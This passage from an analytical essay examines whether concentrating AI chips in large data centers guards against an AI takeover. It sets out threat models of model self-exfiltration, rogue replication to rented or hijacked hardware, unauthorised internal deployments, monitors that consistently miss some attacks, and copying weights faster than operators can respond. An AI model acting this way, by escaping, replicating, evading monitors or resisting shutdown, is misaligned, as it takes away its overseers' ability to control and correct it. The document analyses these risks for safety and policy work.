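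A lower threshold covers more of the hardware that can host a large model, but it is harder to enforce. The drafters are unsure how easily governments could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. For clusters near the limit of 16, the draft treaty would therefore rely mostly on domestic authorities, who can examine sales records, interview the technicians who build data centers, and require owners to report their chips.

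## Does concentration in data centers protect against an AI takeover?

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain so much power that people could no longer overrule them. The claim that large data centers protect against this rests on four premises:

1. An AI capable of a takeover needs a substantial amount of specialized hardware.
2. Few places have that hardware.
3. The people who run those places would notice if an AI misused it.
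4. They could switch the AI off in time, and would choose to do so.

Whether concentration protects against a takeover depends largely on how many agents the AI would need, which nobody knows. It might need millions if it had to outwork human institutions, but only a few if it could do decisive harm with a single cyberattack or a new pathogen.

### The argument at its strongest

Eight chips are enough to run Kimi K3, so a frontier model can run outside a large data center. This refutes the simplest version of the argument that concentration protects against a takeover. But someone can accept that a model might escape and still argue that it would be too weak to take over.

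In a 2023 essay quoted in *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*, Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argues that an escaped model would probably lose influence over time. To keep up with newer models, it would have to train better ones, which takes many GPUs and world-class machine learning skill. If the model had that skill, its original owner could use it for the same research. Leike thinks an escaped model might settle for something less ambitious, such as committing crimes to pay for its computing. He expects that this could still do a lot of damage.

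The hardware figures support him. In LMSYS's test, eight GB300s ran 48 K3 agents with long contexts. At that rate, 100,000 hidden agents would need about 16,700 GB300s, or 0.2% of the AI compute that customers had bought by the end of 2025. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the time, enough for around 4 million such agents. Its agents could outnumber the escaped ones by forty to one, and could find and repair security flaws first.

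This advantage disappears if the company can't trust its own AI. The escaped copy and the company's 4 million agents could be the same model, with the same goals. Leike acknowledges that the owner can safely use the model for research only if the owner's alignment techniques are good enough. So the strongest form of the argument works best against an AI that is hostile because someone stole or modified it, and less well if the original model is hostile too.

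Leike also points out that if better security makes escape harder, the models that still manage it will be more capable, and so more dangerous.

### How much hardware one copy needs

*AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, describes a fictional company called OpenBrain that develops an AI called Agent-2. A reader suggested that Agent-2 could copy itself to only a few servers, whose administrators would surely notice. Kokotajlo replied that OpenBrain could run about a million copies at once on roughly 15% of the world's AI compute. One copy would therefore need something like one ten-millionth of the world's AI chips. He concluded that many servers could host a copy, probably including some academic clusters and hobby projects.

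The true share is probably larger, because Kokotajlo's calculation divides the company's compute among agents that can share one set of weights, while an escaped model needs enough memory to hold all its weights. K3 needs eight GB300s, or about 20 H100-equivalents, which is one millionth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that customers had bought by the end of 2025.

Even a tenfold correction hardly changes his conclusion. The GB200s and GB300s sold by then could form about 306,000 groups big enough for K3. If a hostile AI could use one in a thousand of those groups, it could run around 15,000 agents.

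A single group can do far less. Its 48 agents could finish about 2,300 of the earlier sample coding tasks per day, which makes them a productive team, but they could not compete with a large company or a government.

Spreading a large model over ordinary computers adds very little output. The laptop that runs a compressed K3 generates a third of a token per second, so a thousand of them would produce about 330 tokens per second, fewer than the 541 that eight GB300s produced.

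Smaller models need much less hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on whether AI models could spread between internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. It focuses on models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. At 4.25 bits per parameter, such a model takes up at most 16 GB, or 1% of the size of K3.

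The small models could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, and stronger models could complete the whole process. The tests were simplified, and the researchers had removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

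Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of copies might take days to double. With a doubling time of three days, one copy would become a million in two months if it kept finding vulnerable devices. Defenders would have time to respond, but they couldn't shut down every copy from one central point.

This is good evidence that a self-spreading AI doesn't need specialized hardware. It is much weaker evidence that such an AI could take over, because a model that fits on a TV box is far less capable than K3. A million such models might be a serious nuisance, like today's large networks of infected computers, yet be unable to carry out a complicated plan.

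However, the amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they improve at their past rate. How much this matters depends on what makes an AI dangerous. If the danger comes from a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, a model with that ability will eventually fit on hardware that nobody monitors. If an AI is dangerous only when it is stronger than its opponents, large data centers still matter, because the defenders' models improve too.

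In the first case, concentration gives defenders time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know of or expect a dangerous capability and when malicious people can use it. AISI was describing the delay created by the safeguards that companies build into their leading models, but the need for expensive hardware creates a similar delay.

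Open models may match the best closed ones after only a short delay. AISI cites estimates from 2025 that they were four to eight months behind. Once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the AI no longer has to escape from a data center, because anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

### Whether an AI could obtain hardware by itself

An escaped AI might rent hardware or get it from people willing to supply it. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analyzed a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents outside human control earn money, acquire computing power and run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication.

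The low cost of computing is one reason to take that finding seriously. By the earlier estimate, eight GB300s cost around $12 an hour, or 25 cents an hour for each of 48 K3 agents. That estimate is probably too low, but an agent that could do useful work would cover its costs even at several times that price.

"No decisive barrier" does not mean that replication would be easy, or that current models could do it. AISI has tested the second point. AISI's *RepliBench* divides replication into four abilities:

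- obtaining the model's own weights
- obtaining money or computing power
- getting a copy to run on new hardware
- keeping that copy running without coming back under human control

The benchmark has 20 evaluations, which AISI runs in a closed environment, simulating outside services where possible. In April 2025, the best of seven models was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine in their hardest versions. All the models failed a simulated identity check like those banks use, and AISI concluded that an AI without human helpers would have considerable trouble using ordinary financial services. But it expected better image generators to improve these results soon.

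According to AISI, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power. They had more trouble starting copies of themselves on new hardware and maintaining access to it.

AISI still considered the models unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. For example, a model with a 60% chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. An AI that could try again after a failure would do better, unless the failure exposed it.

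In a 2026 study, Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested whether models including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could copy themselves to other computers. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that the world was quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could spread to thousands of machines. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* also quotes security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He values the research but thinks the results might look much less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring.

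Both could be right, because O'Reilly's objection concerns well-run companies, while a replicating AI could look for badly run ones. But the AI would also need powerful enough machines. Thousands of ordinary office computers would be of little use to a model the size of K3, and companies that own eight-chip AI servers have good reason to monitor such expensive equipment.

Cloud providers are another safeguard, because they know who rents their chips and can cut a customer off. At 25 cents per agent-hour, running 100,000 K3 agents for a year would cost about $220 million, and a customer that large would be well known to its provider. For smaller customers, identity checks matter more, because they help a provider recognize when several accounts belong to the same person.

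Human helpers would make these checks less effective, because a person with real documents can pass an identity check, sign a lease and buy servers. Hyperstack ran K3 on rented chips for $64 an hour, an ordinary expense for a business. A helper might be an admirer of the AI, a criminal who shares its profits, or an employee who doesn't know who the customer is.

Cutting a customer off also requires the provider's cooperation. Leike notes that if the servers' owners are unresponsive or uncooperative, the model's developer would find it very hard to stop the model quickly. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so a government could probably reach the owners of most of it with a few phone calls. The rest belongs to far more owners in many countries.

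### An AI that stays in the data center

An AI does not have to escape to use a large data center, because its developer already runs it in one. It could try to act there without permission as one of the many agents that the developer uses for its own research and programming, and satellite images and power bills would not reveal this activity.

Even a small share of a developer's hardware could run many AI agents. Anthropic was using at least 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One percent of that could run about 24,000 agents at the rate in LMSYS's test.

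METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. The report concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them.

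That conclusion applies to February and March 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. The evidence also had gaps. The companies could redact private information and could leave the project without an announcement, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that had little bearing on its main conclusions.

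The protection here comes from the company's own monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments and reached outside systems. OpenAI now uses an AI to read the written reasoning of other AIs and warn people when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. It says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its own incident.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports figures Anthropic published from a test of its monitor on 40 simulated attacks. The monitor reviewed each attack ten times. It caught 8 every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only sometimes. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

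Those attacks were specially designed to be hard to detect, so the monitor should miss a smaller share of ordinary misbehavior. A long plan also gives the monitor more chances to catch the AI. If it had an independent 10% chance of catching each of 20 suspicious actions, it would catch at least one 88% of the time. But half of the attacks in the test got past the monitor on all ten attempts, which suggests that the chances are not independent. An AI that found an attack the monitor consistently misses could keep using it.

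Concentration makes monitoring easier in one respect, because regulators and outside evaluators have only a few organizations to examine. A few companies run most of the leading closed models on hardware they control or rent from well-known suppliers. METR could not have done a similar study of thousands of unknown hosts.

### Whether operators could switch it off

Unplugging an AI model is harder than it sounds, even if the model stays in data centers. Leading models run on many machines at several sites, and Axios points out that no single plug controls them. Cutting power to one building would stop the agents there but leave the same model running elsewhere. Stopping the model completely would require every company that hosts it to act, possibly in several countries.

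Stopping individual agents is easier. A product from Salesforce's MuleSoft division lets a customer halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs to work. This would not stop an agent that had obtained other credentials or its own copy of the weights.

There may also be little time to respond. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At 10 gigabits per second, copying K3's files to another site would take only about 21 minutes. If the data center limited outgoing traffic to 1 gigabit per second, the copy would take three and a half hours.

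Turning off the original model does not stop a copy that has escaped. Leike considers escape probably irreversible, because copying a model is easy and finding every copy is very hard. Storing a model requires no accelerators, and K3's files fit on an ordinary 2 TB drive. Even if authorities shut down every running copy, someone could still start another from a stored copy years later.

Some proposals would make shutdown more dependable. US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which, according to Lieu's office, would require frontier AI companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their advanced models in an emergency. A separate bill from Moran would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. A replicating AI whose population doubled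 every three days would grow fivefold in those seven days.

In 2024 CNAS proposed building controls into advanced AI chips so that they run only with a valid license, which would let an authority disable them by refusing to renew it. This could stop an AI on hidden or smuggled hardware, which a kill switch at the developer could not do. CNAS acknowledges that existing versions of the technology would need better protection against sophisticated tampering. It also says that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all such chips had these controls, and the millions of chips already in use would be a problem for years.

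### Whether they would

People may hesitate to turn off a service that others depend on, and AISI found early signs of such dependence. During one outage of Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, posts per hour in its main Reddit community rose to more than 30 times the usual number, and many users described anxiety or trouble sleeping. AISI also found that new software tools that connect AI agents to financial services increasingly let the agents carry out transactions themselves, as well as read and analyze data. Hospitals, banks or power companies that came to rely on a model could suffer real harm if it suddenly stopped.

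An operator would also have to act before the evidence was conclusive, because a competent hostile AI would avoid giving clear proof. Shutting down a major model costs its owner a great deal of money and visibly harms customers, while the takeover it might have prevented remains hypothetical.

Some measures can make the decision easier. OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts the burden on the person who wants to keep the agent running. Operators can also replace a suspect model with an older version or a competitor's model, so customers might get lower quality for a few days instead of losing AI altogether. That only works if the companies have tested the replacement and have enough spare hardware to run it, and if the older version is trustworthy.

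A government might have to make the decision during an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at the RAND Corporation about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played senior US national security officials and had to assess what the attack meant before recommending a response to the president. Officials in that position would want to know where the agents were running and whether the owners of those machines would cooperate, but they might not find out either in time.

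The options for stopping an AI are much worse once it has spread beyond the data centers. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) describes work by RAND's Michael Vermeer on three last resorts: building another AI to hunt the first one, shutting down parts of the internet, and destroying electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. All three have mixed chances of success and could do great damage. Shutting down a few data centers would be expensive but much less harmful, which is a good reason to keep powerful models where operators can still do that.

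### The value of a single site

Concentration also makes each site more valuable to anyone who takes control of it. A site with as much compute as Colossus 2, filled with GB300s, could run about 2.7 million K3 agents. To gain the same capacity from separate eight-chip servers, an AI would need more than 55,000 of them, and each one would give someone another chance to notice.

The danger extends beyond a single data center because large operators manage many sites with the same software and staff. A flaw in that software, or a dishonest senior employee, could affect hardware across the company. If a country relies on five companies for most of its AI, including the AI that protects its computer networks, an attacker that took control of one company's systems would both gain a large amount of computing power and weaken the country's defenses.

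Large operators can afford better security than small ones. People also control the electricity supply, and a site that draws a gigawatt cannot be moved or hidden. So a hostile AI would probably hold a captured site only briefly, unless the site's operators didn't realize they had lost control or some of them sided with the AI. Small hidden sites could last for years, but they provide little computing power.

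### Four scenarios

The answer depends on the kind of attack. In October 2026, Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* still classed two of the most serious possibilities, full escape and infiltration from inside a company, as hypothetical. The table's figures are for K3 agents running at the rate in LMSYS's test.

| Scenario | Example of the hardware involved | Protection from concentration |
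|---|---|---|
| One escaped copy | 8 GB300s, running 48 agents | Weak against escape, strong against a takeover that needs large numbers |
| A large hidden population | 16,700 GB300s, running 100,000 agents | Moderate, and stronger if providers check their customers |
| Misuse inside a developer | 10,000 H100-equivalents, running 24,000 agents | Weak before anyone notices, strong afterward |
| An AI backed by a state | 1 million H100-equivalents, running 2.4 million agents | Very weak |

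One escaped copy would be hard to find, and it would be limited mainly by how fast it could run and how many copies of itself it could run. It could still commit fraud, look for allies or wait for better hardware. The concentration of hardware in large data centers would not stop a model that could cause a catastrophe with a few dozen agents.

The argument is strongest for a hidden population of 100,000 agents. In one place, the agents would need about 36 MW for computing, enough for satellites to find the site if someone looked. If they were spread over 2,100 servers in many places, there would be no visible site, but thousands of suppliers, landlords, technicians and administrators might notice something odd. Chip smuggling is a reason not to be too confident in this protection. Smugglers moved an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, almost 16 times the computing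 power this population would need, and governments did not stop the trade.

If an AI acts without permission inside the company that developed it, the company can shut it down as soon as someone recognizes the problem. METR's finding that rogue deployments were not highly robust suggests that this would have worked in early 2026. If the company's own leaders are using the AI to seize power, however, they also control whether it is shut down. Concentration then makes matters worse, because a small group commands millions of agents. Any check has to come from employees, from the cloud companies that own the chips, or from a government.

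A state that supported a hostile AI, perhaps because its leaders believed they controlled it, could give it data centers, electricity and legal protection. A country with 5% of the world's AI compute could run 2.4 million K3 agents without hiding them. Other governments could restrict its supply of chips, and they could see its largest sites from above. But they could shut those sites down without the state's consent only through sabotage or a military attack. Either could start a war, and copies of the weights stored elsewhere would survive.
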